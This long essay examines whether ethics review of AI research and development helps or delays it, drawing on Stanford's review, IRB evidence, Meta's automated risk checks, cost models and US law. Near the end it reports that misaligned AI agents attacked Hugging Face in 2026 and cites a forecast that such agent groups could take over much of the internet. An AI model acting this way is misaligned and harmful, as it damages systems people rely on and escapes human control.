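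Intermountain Health, which runs 33 US hospitals, aims to decide within 30 days whether to proceed with an idea, according to the American Hospital Association's *Avoiding Missteps* (2026), though the slowest projects may take much longer. At another hospital group, CommonSpirit, a 25-member committee has rejected 17 proposed uses of AI. Those rejections are a loss only if some of the proposed uses would have helped patients, which we can't tell from the number alone.

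Duke University's health system spreads the effort over time. Its staff can write reusable tasks for an AI tool that searches and summarises patient records, and *Real-World Adoption, Use, and Governance of an LLM-Based Electronic Health Record Search* (2026) sets out what each task needs before more people may use it:

- **About 1 to 5 users:** more than 85% success on accuracy, completeness and relevance, across at least five patient cases.
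- **About 6 to 20 users:** at least 30 evaluated runs, which must also cover safety, and teaching material for the users.
- **Everyone eligible:** approval by the health system, followed by continuing automated checks.

Under this scheme, a doctor can try an idea without first doing the work needed for a hospital-wide launch. Only two tasks had completed the final stage. The others may have been useful enough on a small scale, or the extra testing may have put their authors off, and Duke could ask them which explanation is right.

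Approved systems continue to take up staff time. Duke oversees clinical algorithms from development until they go out of use, and it had 52 under review when Duke AI Health published *Duke Authors Introduce Framework for Clinical Algorithm Oversight*. If each needed one day of attention a year, they would take up about a quarter of one person's working time, not counting new reviews.

### Meta's attempt to remove the wait

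Meta conducts tens of thousands of risk and compliance reviews a year. Michel Protti, one of its compliance chiefs, says in *How AI Is Ushering in the Next Era of Risk Review* (2026) that experts often spent hours gathering information and filling in forms before a review could begin. Saving one hour on each of 20,000 reviews would free about 12 people for a year.

*Meta plans to replace humans with AI to assess privacy* (Allyn and Bond, 2025) describes a plan, set out in internal Meta documents, to automate up to 90% of risk assessments. In most cases, a product team would fill in a questionnaire and get an "instant decision" listing the risks and the requirements for addressing them. The team would then confirm that it had met those requirements. People would no longer review each project by default.

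Meta disputed parts of the report. It said it was automating only low-risk decisions, although the documents showed that it was considering automation in sensitive areas such as AI safety and risks to young people. Rob Sherman, its deputy chief privacy officer, said that "AI is not making risk decisions at Meta", according to IAPP's *Meta's risk assessment updates look toward holistic approach*. He confirmed the questionnaire and the instant decision, but said that people write the rules in advance and deal with any issue the system flags. By March 2026, Protti was describing a process in which AI usually makes a first pass and experts check it.

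According to both accounts, Meta wanted to reduce waiting and staff effort. Shibu (2025) reports in *Meta Lays Off Risk Employees As Technology Takes Over Jobs* that Meta also cut jobs in its risk division in October 2025, and that Protti told staff technology could now handle routine work.

An instant decision causes almost no delay, but it is worthwhile only if the review still finds the important risks. Zvika Krieger, a former director of responsible innovation at Meta, said that some earlier self-assessments had become box-ticking exercises that missed significant risks. Product teams were judged partly on how quickly they launched, so they had little reason to look for problems. Meta says that it audits the automated decisions. If it published how often those audits overturn a decision, outsiders could judge what it gave up for speed.

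### How long a review delays a project

The Stanford figures cover effort but not days of waiting, so a calculation needs some assumed times. Suppose a first round takes three weeks, and a project that has to respond needs two more. In the ESR's first year, 16 of 41 projects (39%) had to respond. The mean wait is therefore

3 + (16/41 × 2) ≈ 3.8 weeks.

No single project waits 3.8 weeks. Twenty-five of them wait three weeks and the other 16 wait five.

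How much this matters depends on how long the project is:

| Length of project | Mean wait as a share of that length |
|---|---|
| Two years | 3.6% |
| Six months | 15% |
| 11 days | 241% |

*Rewriting Bun in Rust* describes how Jarred Sumner used Anthropic's model Claude in 2026 to port Bun, a program of about 535,000 lines, to Rust in 11 days. Porting a program would hardly need an ethics review, but teams can now do some AI research at a similar pace. For an 11-day research project, a 3.8-week wait for review would more than triple the time from proposal to result.

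The two-year project may lose no time at all if the review runs alongside something else that has to happen anyway, such as negotiating a contract. The review then adds only the time by which it outlasts the contract:

added delay = review time − contracting time, or zero if contracting takes longer.

| Contracting takes | Added delay for the 25 projects | Added delay for the 16 projects | Mean added delay |
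|---|---|---|---|
| No time | 3 weeks | 5 weeks | 3.8 weeks |
| 2 weeks | 1 week | 3 weeks | 1.8 weeks |
| 4 weeks | None | 1 week | 0.4 weeks |
| 5 weeks or more | None | None | None |

If contracting took four weeks, 16 teams would still start a week late, even though the mean wait for review is only 3.8 weeks. A funder should therefore plan around the slower projects. Contracts for Dilts's cancer trials took about 11 weeks, which would have left plenty of time for review.

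If the review and the data agreement proceed at the same time and the panel asks a team to use different data, the lawyers may have to start again on the agreement. The panel can reduce this risk by sending its comments on data and partners first. Running the two together also depends on teams starting both at once, and Goldfarb's observation suggests that many won't without a deadline.

A funder could go further and run the ethics review alongside the review of scientific merit, which would save each successful team a few weeks. But the ethics panel would then have to read every application, not just the likely winners. If one in five applications succeeds, the panel would have five times as much to read. That is probably not worthwhile for small grants, though it may be for a handful of large ones.

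### When AI speeds up the research

If AI tools shorten projects while review panels work at the same pace, review takes up a growing share of the total time. A board that meets once a month is too slow for an 11-day project, even if it decides at its first meeting on the proposal, because a proposal that arrives on a random day waits about 15 days on average for the next meeting.

Faster research also means more proposals. Suppose a panel can decide 10 cases a month and AI helps researchers submit 12. Even if the panel works as fast as before, the backlog grows by two a month, and after a year 24 proposals are waiting, almost two and a half months of work. *A multisite study of performance drivers among institutional review boards* (Caligiuri, Allen and colleagues, 2017) analysed 807 clinical trials at five University of California campuses and identified workload as a factor in approval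 times.

A panel could reduce delays by reviewing a whole programme of work instead of each experiment. Ten 11-day experiments take about 16 weeks. Reviewing them separately, one after another, would add 38 weeks of waiting, while a single review of the programme would add 3.8 weeks. The panel would approve limits on the data, who may be exposed to the system and what the team may release, and the team would return only if it wanted to exceed those limits. However, the panel would see less detail, and broad limits may allow an experiment that nobody had thought of.

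If reviewers promised to reply within two working days on projects that triage assigns to light review, the wait would add less than a fifth to an 11-day project. Larger projects could keep the slower process.

Fast software development also weakens one reason for reviewing early. If a team can rebuild its software in two weeks, it loses little by making a prototype first and changing it after a review, and the panel can test the prototype instead of relying on a forecast. Reviewing later doesn't help when the work itself could hurt someone, or when the team can't reverse a step, such as collecting people's private data or publishing a model's weights. A panel could let the team build freely and require approval only before those steps.

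## Whether review improves projects or prevents harm

People who say that a review "works" may mean that researchers like it, that projects change because of it, or that it prevents harm. Any of these can happen without the others. The team building an AI tutor could enjoy talking with the panel and change nothing. It could add a test for struggling students and later find that those students still fall behind. It could also resent a review that kept a bad product out of a school.

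| Result | Evidence it needs |
|---|---|
| Researchers like the review | Anonymous answers from everybody who went through it, including people who gave up |
| The project changes | Plans from before and after the review, set against plans from similar projects that had none |
| The review prevents harm | A count of harm over several years in reviewed and unreviewed projects |

### What Stanford's researchers said

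To evaluate the first year of Stanford's Ethics and Society Review (ESR), Bernstein and colleagues surveyed the lead researcher on each of the 35 seed grants and heard from 23 projects. They then interviewed 16 researchers from 15 projects, for 30 to 60 minutes each, between December 2020 and February 2021. Five of those projects had gone through at least one iteration.

| Survey result | All respondents | Asked to iterate | Not asked to iterate |
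|---|---|---|---|
| Would submit to the ESR again | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Would do so only if required | Not given | 0% | 37% |
| The ESR influenced the project's design | 58% | 67% | Not given |
| The ESR made public criticism less likely | 73% | 100% | Not given |

The people who had to do more work liked the review more. Perhaps they valued a real exchange with the panel or were relieved to have passed.

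The version of *Ethics and Society Review* published in PNAS (Bernstein, Levi and colleagues, 2021) gives margins of error for two of these results. The 58% could be anywhere from 37% to 77%, and the 100% could be as low as 87%. Those ranges fit 26 respondents, 15 of whom reported an influence, so a few projects probably submitted more than one response. Only ten seed-grant teams had to iterate, so the 67% describes a small number of people, and one different answer could have closed the gap between it and the 58%.

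The margins don't account for the 12 projects that never replied. If one person from each had replied, the 58% could have been as low as 39% (if all 12 said the ESR had no influence) or as high as 71% (if all 12 said it did).

"Influence" is also a loose word. In the interviews, researchers had to say whether the process had led to concrete changes in the design, and far fewer could point to one:

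- **Four named a change.** Two of them described significant ones, including the engineer who thought of rebuilding the project around privacy. Another had changed how the team worked with local experts, and the fourth had changed its approach to privacy and misuse.
- **Six were too early in their work to say,** though they expected the review to shape it.
- **Five saw no change.**
- **One would have considered a change,** but the panel's comments were about data that the team had already collected.

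The last case is a small piece of evidence for reviewing early, since even a review before funding came too late. Asking the same people the same questions again two years later could have settled the six uncertain cases.

The review had a clearer effect on what researchers thought about. Eight interviewees said it had raised issues that were new to them, and six others had thought harder about issues they already knew. A psychologist learned about the possible ethical implications of the project's AI work by discussing the statement with a colleague on the grant. When the interviewers asked people what research ethics they normally dealt with, only three mentioned anything outside what an institutional review board (IRB) covers. But more thought doesn't always improve a project. One engineer who had replied to the panel twice called the last round busy work, because the questions "weren't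 going to change our research design in any way".

### Why the survey cannot show an effect

The survey has no comparison group. Researchers often revise their plans between applying for a grant and starting work, so some of the 15 people who reported an influence might have made similar changes anyway. A survey of researchers who won similar grants without a review would have given some idea of how many.

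Bernstein and colleagues acknowledge that they also have no baseline, because they asked about attitudes only after the review. The sample's bias towards people who accept the review affects these results too.

All the results rely on what researchers said about themselves. The team sensibly used interviewers from outside the ESR and the funding programme, and one of the founders, a dean who supervised some of the participants, did not analyse the data. But participants had a reason to be polite, because the interviewers told them that a report, without names, would go to the executive committee of the institute funding them.

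The survey could also understate the effect of review. A researcher may absorb a panel's suggestion and later remember it as the team's own idea, and one who prepared carefully for the review may have had little left to change. The true effect on projects could therefore be larger or smaller than 58%, and we can't tell which from the survey.

Comparing documents would give better evidence than relying on researchers' memories. Nishi and colleagues compared conference papers before and after they received an ethics flag, and Stanford could compare its old proposals with the papers that came out of them.

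The 73% who thought the ESR made public criticism less likely were predicting its effect on their reputations. This doesn't show that the ESR prevents harm, because people don't always criticise harmful projects and sometimes criticise harmless ones.

### What Stanford has measured since

No later evaluation of the ESR's effects seems to have been published. Stanford University promises continual evaluation on its *Ethics & Society Review* page, but the page gives results only from the first year. Staff record the risks and proposed precautions for every project, according to Stanford HAI's 2024 letter to the US National Science Foundation, but these records don't show whether teams took the precautions.

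Stanford HAI also says that the process fosters an ethical mindset that could influence researchers' later work. That is plausible, but the letter doesn't measure it.

The same letter more usefully recommends that the foundation's reviewers ask whether a project has a way to detect harm, and that the foundation judge a project's success partly by whether it caused any. If the ESR did the same with its own projects, it would start to collect evidence, which nobody has yet, about whether reviewed projects cause harm.

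### What IRBs have shown

IRBs are much older than the ESR, but neither of the two US agencies that oversee them had assessed how well their reviews protect people, according to *Institutional Review Boards* (2023). The report is by the US Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress.

The agencies inspect boards only to check that they follow the regulations. The Food and Drug Administration averaged 133 inspections a year, and the other agency aimed for three or four routine ones. The US has about 2,300 boards, so at that rate inspectors would visit each board about once every 17 years.

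GAO says the effectiveness of IRBs is hard to measure because no validated measure exists and because IRBs are only one of several protections for people in research. If a drug trial injures nobody, the reason may be the board, the company's safety staff, a careful doctor or luck. The government accepted GAO's recommendation to look for ways to measure effectiveness.

IRBs may prevent harm despite this lack of evidence. Today's rules would plainly forbid the Tuskegee study, and it is hard to believe that boards have never stopped anything similar. But the Associated Press exposed that study in 1972, two years before the law on IRBs, and public attitudes to such research might have changed even without the boards.

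*Reimagining Human Research Protections for 21st Century Science* describes a study in which Lidz and colleagues documented 104 reviews by 20 panels at 10 large medical institutions. The panels consistently discussed the consent form and asked for changes in 88% of the reviews where they discussed it. Yet half of the reviews did not compare risks with benefits. Among reviews of studies with more than minimal risk, 21% did not address ways to reduce it.

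A board may have skipped some of these topics because the plan already dealt with them well. Still, these boards would have scored highly on a count of changes, even if most of the changes were to the wording of a form. An evaluation of AI review should therefore count changes to data, models, tests and release separately from changes to documents.

In 2009, GAO reported that it had sent three independent boards a fictitious plan involving a medical device, and one board approved it. That board agreed not to take on new studies of products regulated by the Food and Drug Administration, and later closed. Three boards are far too few to estimate a failure rate, but the method would suit a panel that reviews AI projects. A funder could occasionally submit an invented proposal containing a serious risk, if the panellists had agreed to this in advance. The funder would learn whether the panel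 notices risks, but not whether real teams act on its comments.

### Social scientists in the laboratory

The strongest sign that questions from outsiders can change research comes from Socio-Technical Integration Research (STIR), a project that had no review panel. Erik Fisher of Arizona State University ran the project, which placed social scientists and humanities scholars in laboratories studying subjects such as nanotechnology, synthetic biology and neuroscience.

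Fisher's report, available on the grants database Grantome, covers 30 studies in 13 countries, each meant to last 12 weeks. A visitor to a laboratory would regularly take a researcher through a set of questions, called a decision protocol, about a decision the researcher was making. They discussed the goal, the problems that had come up, what the researcher could do differently and whom the work might affect. The laboratory's staff were free to ignore anything that came out of these talks.

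At first, many of the researchers didn't think they had anything to discuss. In *STIR*, Fisher and Guston (2011) quote a laboratory director who told a visitor, "We don't really make decisions around here." Later, during a conversation, a researcher there said, "I guess this really is a decision!"

In 93% of the studies, researchers came to see their work differently. In 83% they discussed values more, and in 66% they adjusted their procedures or the direction of their research. The visitors could choose whether to use the protocol, so the studies can be grouped by how often they used it. The report doesn't give a separate figure for infrequent use, so the nine in the table is inferred from its totals.

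| Use of the protocol to structure the talks | Studies | Studies with a change in practice |
|---|---|---|
| Frequent | 11 | 11 |
| Infrequent | 11 | 9 |
| None | 8 | 0 |

This pattern suggests that a friendly outsider with no set of questions changes little. But nobody assigned the protocol at random. Visitors would find it easier to use in laboratories that welcomed the questions, and those laboratories may also have been more willing to change. The visitors recorded the results themselves, and they naturally hoped to have made a difference. STIR also did not follow any laboratories without a visitor.

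The changes also varied widely. In one laboratory, several people started wearing lab coats again after a visitor's talk about ethics and safety prompted an argument. In another, a researcher studying whether nanoparticles in dishwasher detergent stick to plates had found nothing in the wash cycle. The researcher switched to the drying cycle, an idea that had come up during the protocol, and got revealing results. A third laboratory shortened a treatment process by nearly 15 hours.

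Lab coats may prevent an injury, but the other two changes mainly made the research better or faster. None of the three shows that a laboratory avoided harming society, though they do suggest that questions about society don't have to slow research down.

A review panel reads a plan once and perhaps sees a few replies, whereas a STIR visitor could raise a question while someone was making a decision. That may be why so many of these laboratories changed something. CSPO's *Socio-Technical Integration Research (STIR)* page lists a grant of $540,000 for 20 planned studies, or $27,000 each. That is too much for a small project, but a team could discuss the same questions with an outside colleague once a month for very little money.

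### How much harm a review must prevent

Without good evidence of how much harm reviews prevent, a funder can still work out how much they would need to prevent. A review pays for itself if

share of harm prevented = cost of review ÷ (chance of harm × size of harm).

Suppose that a review costs a project $5,000 in staff time and $73,000 in delay (the 3.8-week wait calculated earlier, at about $19,000 a week), and that the project has a 2% chance of doing $20 million in harm. These figures are invented. The expected harm is $400,000, so the review must prevent about 20% of it to justify its total cost of $78,000. If the review runs alongside the contract and causes no delay, it costs only $5,000 and needs to prevent about 1%.

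| Chance of $20 million in harm | Expected harm | Share to prevent if review costs $78,000 | Share to prevent if review costs $5,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | $20,000 | Impossible (390%) | 25% |
| 0.5% | $100,000 | 78% | 5% |
| 1% | $200,000 | 39% | 2.5% |
| 2% | $400,000 | 19.5% | 1.3% |
| 5% | $1 million | 7.8% | 0.5% |
| 10% | $2 million | 3.9% | 0.3% |

On the safest projects, the slow review would cost more than the harm it prevented, even if it prevented all of it. On the riskiest, it would need to prevent only one harm in 25 to cover its cost. Stanford University says that its panel's exchanges with researchers take one to two weeks. If that were the whole delay, the review would cost $24,000 to $43,000, and on a project with a 2% risk of harm it would have to prevent 6–11% of the harm to cover that cost.

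A review prevents harm only if the panel notices the problem, the team changes the project and the change works. Suppose the panel notices half of the problems, a quarter of the teams told about a problem make a real change, and half of those changes work. The quarter comes from the Stanford interviews, for lack of a better estimate. The review would then prevent about 6% of the harm (0.5 × 0.25 × 0.5). For a project with a 2% chance of causing harm, that would easily justify the $5,000 review but not the $78,000 one, which would require at least a 6% chance.

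The calculation so far leaves out beneficial projects that the review stops. If the review also has a 1% chance of ending a project that would have brought $5 million in benefits, it costs another $50,000 on average. The cheap review then has to prevent about 14% of the harm, instead of 1%, to break even. Someone who worries about deterrence and someone who worries about harm could therefore disagree about the review even if they differed only in their estimates of this loss.

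The expected cost of rare disasters is harder to estimate. A one-in-10,000 chance of $20 billion in harm has the same expected cost as the bottom row of the table, but nobody can tell from reading a proposal whether the risk is one in 10,000 or one in a million, which would make the expected cost a hundred times lower. The calculation also assumes that the harm would not have happened anyway. If another laboratory does the same work a month later without a review, the first laboratory's precautions may have prevented very little.

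### A trial that could settle the question

A funder could replace most of these guesses by assigning proposals at random:

1. The funder chooses the projects it wants to support on merit, then a computer sends half of them to review and releases the money to the rest.
2. Every team files its plan at the start and again after six months. Assessors who don't know which teams had a review look for changes to data, models, tests and release.
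3. After two years, outside testers examine whatever each team has built and look for serious faults.
4. For at least five more years, a separate group records who uses the results, what harm and good they do, and which projects ended early.

The funder should publish in advance what it will count as a fault, a harm or a benefit, so that neither side can pick the measure that suits it.

The main obstacle is size, because serious harm is rare. For an 80% chance of detecting a real difference at the usual 5% level of significance, each group needs about

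7.84 × [p(1 − p) + q(1 − q)] ÷ (p − q)²

proposals, where p is the share with the outcome in one group and q the share in the other. The ESR reviewed about 160 proposals in its first five years, or 32 a year. The rates in the table are again invented.

| Outcome | Without review | With review | Proposals needed in total | Years at Stanford's pace |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Substantial change to the plan | 10% | 25% | About 200 | 6 |
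| Serious fault in what the team built | 40% | 25% | About 300 | 9 |
| Serious harm, if review halves it | 2% | 1% | About 4,600 | 145 |
| Serious harm, if review cuts it by a fifth | 2% | 1.6% | About 35,000 | 1,100 |

A few universities working together could find out within two or three years of enrolment whether review changes plans and whether it reduces faults, the closest practical proxy for harm. Only a large national funder might be able to measure harm itself, and even it would probably miss a reduction in harm as small as one fifth.

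The half of the projects left unreviewed in the trial would get the usual treatment, because most universities have no such review now. Some people would still object to leaving risky projects unreviewed, and their objection is stronger for projects that could help somebody make a weapon. A funder would have to send those straight to the panel, so the trial would not measure the effect of review on the projects for which it may matter most.

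A trial comparing reviewed with unreviewed projects would understate the effect of review if researchers shared what they learned from it. For example, if a panel tells one team that a dataset is biased, another team may hear of it and drop the dataset too. Assigning whole departments instead of single projects would reduce this problem but require more proposals. Teams will also know whether they had a review, and those without one may behave better because they are being watched. Harm is also hard to trace because other people may build on a published model without telling its makers. Both the panels and the AI may have changed a good deal by the time the results arrive.

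The trial starts with finished applications, so it can't measure how many researchers never apply. That would require comparing whole calls for proposals, as suggested earlier.

A smaller trial would avoid the most serious part of the ethical objection. Bernstein and colleagues thought that staff or junior researchers could triage proposals, which would spare the professors from reviewing about half of them. A funder that did this could send the clearly risky projects to the full panel, give the clearly safe ones a light review, and randomly assign to one or the other only the projects in between, where reasonable people could disagree about whether a full review is worth the time.

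## Telling a safeguard from bureaucratic gatekeeping

Until a funder runs such a trial, people will argue about compulsory review based largely on how they expect panels to behave. A review is compulsory if a team must complete it to get funding, data or a government licence.

### The case against compulsory review

Critics argue that review panels have an incentive to be too cautious, because people hurt by an approved project can blame the panel, while nobody knows who would have been helped by a blocked one. The Institute for Progress writes that institutional review boards (IRBs) have "strong incentives to avoid regulatory sanctions" and weaker ones to get valuable research done quickly. It describes patients who die waiting for a delayed treatment as an "invisible graveyard". Simon Whitney, in comments published by Scott Alexander, says that those who suffer are "the public who struggle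 with disease and death in our daily lives". Even the US health department acknowledged in 2011 that some boards tend to overestimate risks.

This is a strong argument against review panels that regulators can punish. Stanford's panel, which opposed none of its first 41 proposals, has almost the opposite incentive, because its members face no penalty for approving a harmful project. If a government made such reviews compulsory and punished mistakes, panels would probably become as cautious as IRBs.

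Software engineers have a partial remedy. One of Alexander's readers describes how Google decides in advance how often a service may crash. The people responsible have to keep crashes close to that number, so if the service crashes too rarely, they should release changes faster. A funder could likewise count long waits and lost projects as failures of its panel, along with the harms the panel missed. It couldn't set an exact target, because serious harms are much rarer than crashes.

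Critics also expect a panel's remit to grow. The sociologist Sarah Babb, whose work the Institute for Progress summarises, argues that IRBs have drifted from protecting participants towards protecting their institutions from penalties, and that paperwork has gradually displaced ethical judgement. Review can also expand without a regulator. An employee of a large technology company told Alexander that whenever a launch goes wrong, the company adds a process that would have prevented that problem, and nobody has a reason to remove one. The employee said dozens of people could block a simple feature over the colour of a button.

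A panel could give each question on its form an expiry date and renew the question only if the answers had changed some projects. Questions about severe but rare dangers would need an exemption, since they might be worth asking even if they change nothing for years.

Some of the harms a panel considers are politically disputed. If an AI tutor lets a school employ fewer teachers, a teachers' union will call that a harm, while a taxpayer may call it a saving. A panel that makes the team protect teachers' jobs takes a side on a question that voters and school boards usually settle. The panel also favours one side if it does nothing, but that doesn't give a group of professors the authority to choose.

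It would be better to limit what the panel can require. The panel could make the team measure and publish the number of students per teacher, and let schools interpret the figure. It could require a redesign only for harms that people of different political views recognise, such as injuries or stolen medical records. This rule would protect teachers less, since the panel could only advise the team to design the tutor around them.

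Adam Thierer, of the free-market R Street Institute, defends "permissionless innovation", the idea that people should be free to try new technologies unless somebody can show a good reason to stop them. In *Adam Thierer Testimony*, he told Congress that existing laws already cover much of what people fear from AI. He quoted the Massachusetts attorney general, who said that laws on consumer protection, discrimination and data security apply to AI "just as they would in any other context". Thierer also pointed out that California's Democratic governor, Gavin Newsom, had vetoed a major AI bill and told the state's privacy regulator that it had "overstepped".

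Existing law works best when the victim knows what happened and can sue someone who can pay. A student held back by a biased tutor may never find out, and the maker of a published model may no longer exist. Newsom's actions show that politicians on both sides worry about overreach, but each rule still has to be judged separately.

The last objection is about competition with China. At an April 2025 House hearing on the Chinese AI company DeepSeek, a lawmaker warned against burdensome rules while China was "racing ahead with fewer constraints" (Tech Policy Press, *transcript house hearing on deepseek*). Representative Jodey Arrington argued at a Texas festival in September 2026 that the US should err on the side of innovation, partly because it needs to beat China. A former chief executive of the jobs website Indeed called the argument about China false (Foxhall and Dey, 2026, *U.S. should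 err on the side of AI innovation, U.S. Rep. says*).

The objection is weak for most projects, since delaying an AI school tutor by a month won't affect the balance of power between the US and China. It is much stronger for frontier models, because a rule that binds only the most careful developers could give the lead to a careless one. That risk is a reason to apply the rule to every developer and seek agreements with other countries, though both sides tend to understate how hard this is.

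### The case for compulsory review

Supporters' first argument is that AI research can affect people who never consented to it. Patients can refuse to join a drug trial or leave halfway through, but teachers can't opt out of a market in which schools buy AI tutors, and nobody can ask next year's students whether they mind. A review makes someone responsible for raising these people's interests while the team can still change its plans.

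A panel's approval is a poor substitute for consent, since teachers never chose Stanford's professors to represent them. The case for relying on a panel is stronger if affected people sit on it or can complain to it. Workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website for small paid tasks, already complain to IRBs. A researcher there can reject a finished task and refuse to pay for it. If a worker's acceptance rate falls below about 98%, other clients may stop offering work, and Amazon doesn't mediate. One worker told Alexander that contacting the researcher's IRB, or just mentioning it, often settled a dispute.

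Those workers were taking part in the research, so the board was responsible for them. A pre-development panel could offer something similar to people outside a study by requiring every project to publish the panel's address. Publishing it would take almost no effort, but somebody would have to answer the messages.

Supporters also say that voluntary ethics efforts reach only researchers who are willing to take part. In interviews with 20 computer scientists, Do and colleagues found that none tried to anticipate unintended consequences unless somebody required it.

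Companies can also choose which checks to accept. In September 2026 Anthropic promised outside evaluators the kind of access employees have. White reports in *AI leaders support call to slow pace of frontier development* that Anthropic had also decided not to submit its Claude Mythos 5.1 model to the UK's AI Security Institute for testing. A company may have good reasons to prefer one evaluator to another, but the public can't rely on a check the company is free to decline.

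Sceptics reply that unwilling teams will write whatever gets their project approved. Some will, as the superficial impact statements at NeurIPS suggest. A requirement only ensures that a reviewer sees the plan. The reviewer still has to notice an empty answer and send it back.

The remaining argument is that early changes are cheap. By itself, this gives teams a reason to seek a review but doesn't justify requiring one, because a team that saves money by fixing a fault early already has an incentive to do so. The case for requiring a review is strongest when the team would pay for a change that benefits someone else. For example, testing a tutor on students who are likely to drop out costs the developers money, but most of the benefit goes to those students.

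### When review only makes a project look ethical

Other critics think review does too little. They worry that a panel gives credibility to projects it has barely changed, a practice often called ethics washing.

A clinical researcher gave Alexander an example from medicine. A hospital joined a two-year study of a drug that might damage the liver, and its IRB took six months longer than most to approve the work. The doctor in charge then left patients' liver tests unread, sometimes for a month or more. The researcher raised the problem, but returned six months later to find that nobody had read any results since the previous visit, including one at a critical level. The hospital reported this to its IRB, and the doctor blamed a junior colleague. The IRB acknowledged the report and took no further action.

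The researcher concluded that such boards provide "the illusion of safety". This is one person's account, and other boards may do much better. But it shows that a review can be both slow and ineffective, so a long wait isn't evidence that the reviewers are being careful.

An AI panel could go wrong in the same way. Most of the Stanford researchers who answered the survey thought the review made public criticism of their project less likely. If a company could advertise a tutor as "ethically approved", schools might ask fewer questions about it than if there had been no review.

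Defenders correctly reply that a panel should change little when a plan is already good. But if the panel publishes only its approval, an outsider can't tell whether the plan was good or the panel was weak. The panel could publish a short account, such as: "We read the plan in March and asked for a test on struggling students. We have not seen the finished product." A school that read this would know to ask for the test results. The funder could also forbid teams from using the review in advertising.

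### What US law allows

The First Amendment to the US Constitution, which protects free speech, restricts governments, so it doesn't stop a private university, foundation or company from reviewing work that it pays for. It does apply to state universities and federal agencies, although a public funder has more freedom to set conditions on its own grants than to control research it doesn't fund.

*Governing AI R&D* (Mark and Scher, 2025) examines how courts would probably treat two kinds of government control. Under approval regulation, a developer would need a licence to train or release a model. Under research classification, the government would make some AI findings secret, as it does with parts of nuclear science. Mark and Scher want governments to restrain dangerous AI, which makes their doubts about the legality of some of these measures more convincing.

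Classification is the harder of the two to defend. A government order that forbids publication is called a prior restraint, and courts nearly always reject it. The government has to show that publication "will surely result in direct, immediate, and irreparable damage". In 1971 it failed to show this for the Pentagon Papers, a secret study of the Vietnam War. In 1979 a lower court did stop the magazine *The Progressive* from printing an article about how a hydrogen bomb works, but the government dropped the case after a newspaper published similar material.

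In 2025, Mark and Scher found no demonstration that AI was destructive in this sense. The government could now cite the 2026 attack by OpenAI's agents on the AI company Hugging Face, but that attack did little damage and would hardly prove that publishing a particular paper is certain to cause a disaster.

A licence is easier to defend because it sets out a procedure instead of banning speech outright. If a court decides that the licence restricts speech, it will look for four safeguards:

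- clear standards for granting or refusing a licence
- a prompt decision
- a chance to challenge the decision in court
- a burden on the government to justify a refusal.

The last of these safeguards is hard to reconcile with what many supporters of licensing want. Mark and Scher themselves describe a system in which a developer must show that a model is safe before getting permission. If the government has to prove that the model is dangerous instead, it often won't be able to, particularly before the model is built. Mark and Scher think the safeguards would be unnecessary if a court found that the licence had nothing to do with the content of speech.

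| Rule | Probable treatment | What the government must show |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody may publish a certain AI finding | Classic prior restraint | Direct, immediate and irreparable damage |
| A model needs a licence that depends on what it may tell users | Restriction based on content | A compelling interest and a narrowly drawn rule |
| A model needs a licence that depends on matters such as security | Restriction that ignores content | An important interest and a rule closely related to it |
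| A private funder reviews its own grants | Outside the First Amendment | Nothing |

A test of whether a model will explain how to make a biological weapon could fall under the second row. Mark and Scher think the government might still win. In 2010 the Supreme Court let it bar a group from teaching peaceful conflict resolution to designated terrorist organisations, without proof that those organisations were planning to attack the US. More abstract fears, such as losing control of a future model, might persuade fewer judges.

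The answer also depends on which part of an AI system the government wants to control. In the 1990s an academic needed a licence to publish an encryption program. A lower court treated the program as speech because researchers used it to exchange ideas. Mark and Scher infer that training algorithms, which people write and discuss, probably have some protection, but that a model's weights probably don't because they are instructions to a machine. The Supreme Court has never ruled on either.

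When a project is reviewed before development, it may consist only of ideas and algorithms. A law requiring professors to get permission before studying a new learning method would therefore be harder to defend than one requiring permission to release a finished model. Mark and Scher expect courts to protect academic research more strongly than commercial research.

Academic freedom is also a concern where the First Amendment doesn't apply. A panel that dislikes a subject, such as predicting crime, could keep a whole university from studying it without announcing a ban. Researchers could look for money elsewhere, but that is little help if the work needs an expensive computer. A panel can reduce this danger by letting researchers choose their questions and reviewing only what they will build, test on people or release. It should also publish the subjects of projects it opposes, so that others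 can notice a pattern.

A federal licensing system would also need a new law. In 2022 the Supreme Court ruled that an agency needs clear permission from Congress to decide questions of major economic or political importance, and in 2024 it told judges to stop deferring to agencies' readings of the law. Mark and Scher conclude that no existing agency has the authority to license AI models in general.

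Even with a new law, writing the rules could be slow. The White House can take up to 90 days to review a proposed rule, the public then usually gets 30 to 60 days to comment, and a final White House review can take another 90. Together, these steps can take seven or eight months, or about a year if a complicated rule gets 180 days of comments. The agency also needs time to draft the rule and answer every comment. Congress could exempt the agency from some of these steps, which would save time but give critics less chance to point out mistakes.

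Congress may not agree on such a law soon. Londono (2026), in *The New Congress Has a Unique Opportunity for a Sensible Approach*, writes that many new members want strict AI regulation but would have to get it past a president who prefers light regulation. Londono, who writes for the libertarian Cato Institute, hopes the result will be modest rules that address the core concerns.

### When delay is a cost and when it is the aim

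In September 2026, some of the people building the most powerful AI systems asked for the work to slow down. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, argued for this because AI had begun to speed up the development of its own successors, a process called recursive self-improvement, and because the attack on Hugging Face had shown what a group of misaligned agents could do. He feared that within 6 to 12 months a more capable group could take over much of the internet. This is a personal forecast, but Dario Amodei is the chief executive of Anthropic, which sells the technology.

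The plan has three steps. Independent evaluators would work inside AI companies, companies in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of progress, and governments would then seek agreements with authoritarian countries. Amodei stressed that "pacing does not mean halting". In November, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) turned the plan into five principles for a law, including a speed limit to prevent full recursive self-improvement. It still called a pause "both infeasible and undesirable".

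According to White, the heads of OpenAI, xAI and Google DeepMind supported the September plan, though DeepMind's Demis Hassabis thought parts of it needed more work. Microsoft's Satya Nadella supported independent evaluators but also wanted to spread AI's benefits faster. According to Huamani's *Divisions emerge in the tech industry* (2026), some technology leaders resented the suggestion that their companies couldn't ensure safety on their own. Nvidia's chief executive took the opposite view to Amodei's, saying, "Run as fast as you can" (quoted in Slashdot, *Anthropic Commits to Independent AI Evaluators, Wants Slower Development*, 2026). A Chinese government spokesman accused US companies of "fearmongering" and said China had no plans to slow down.

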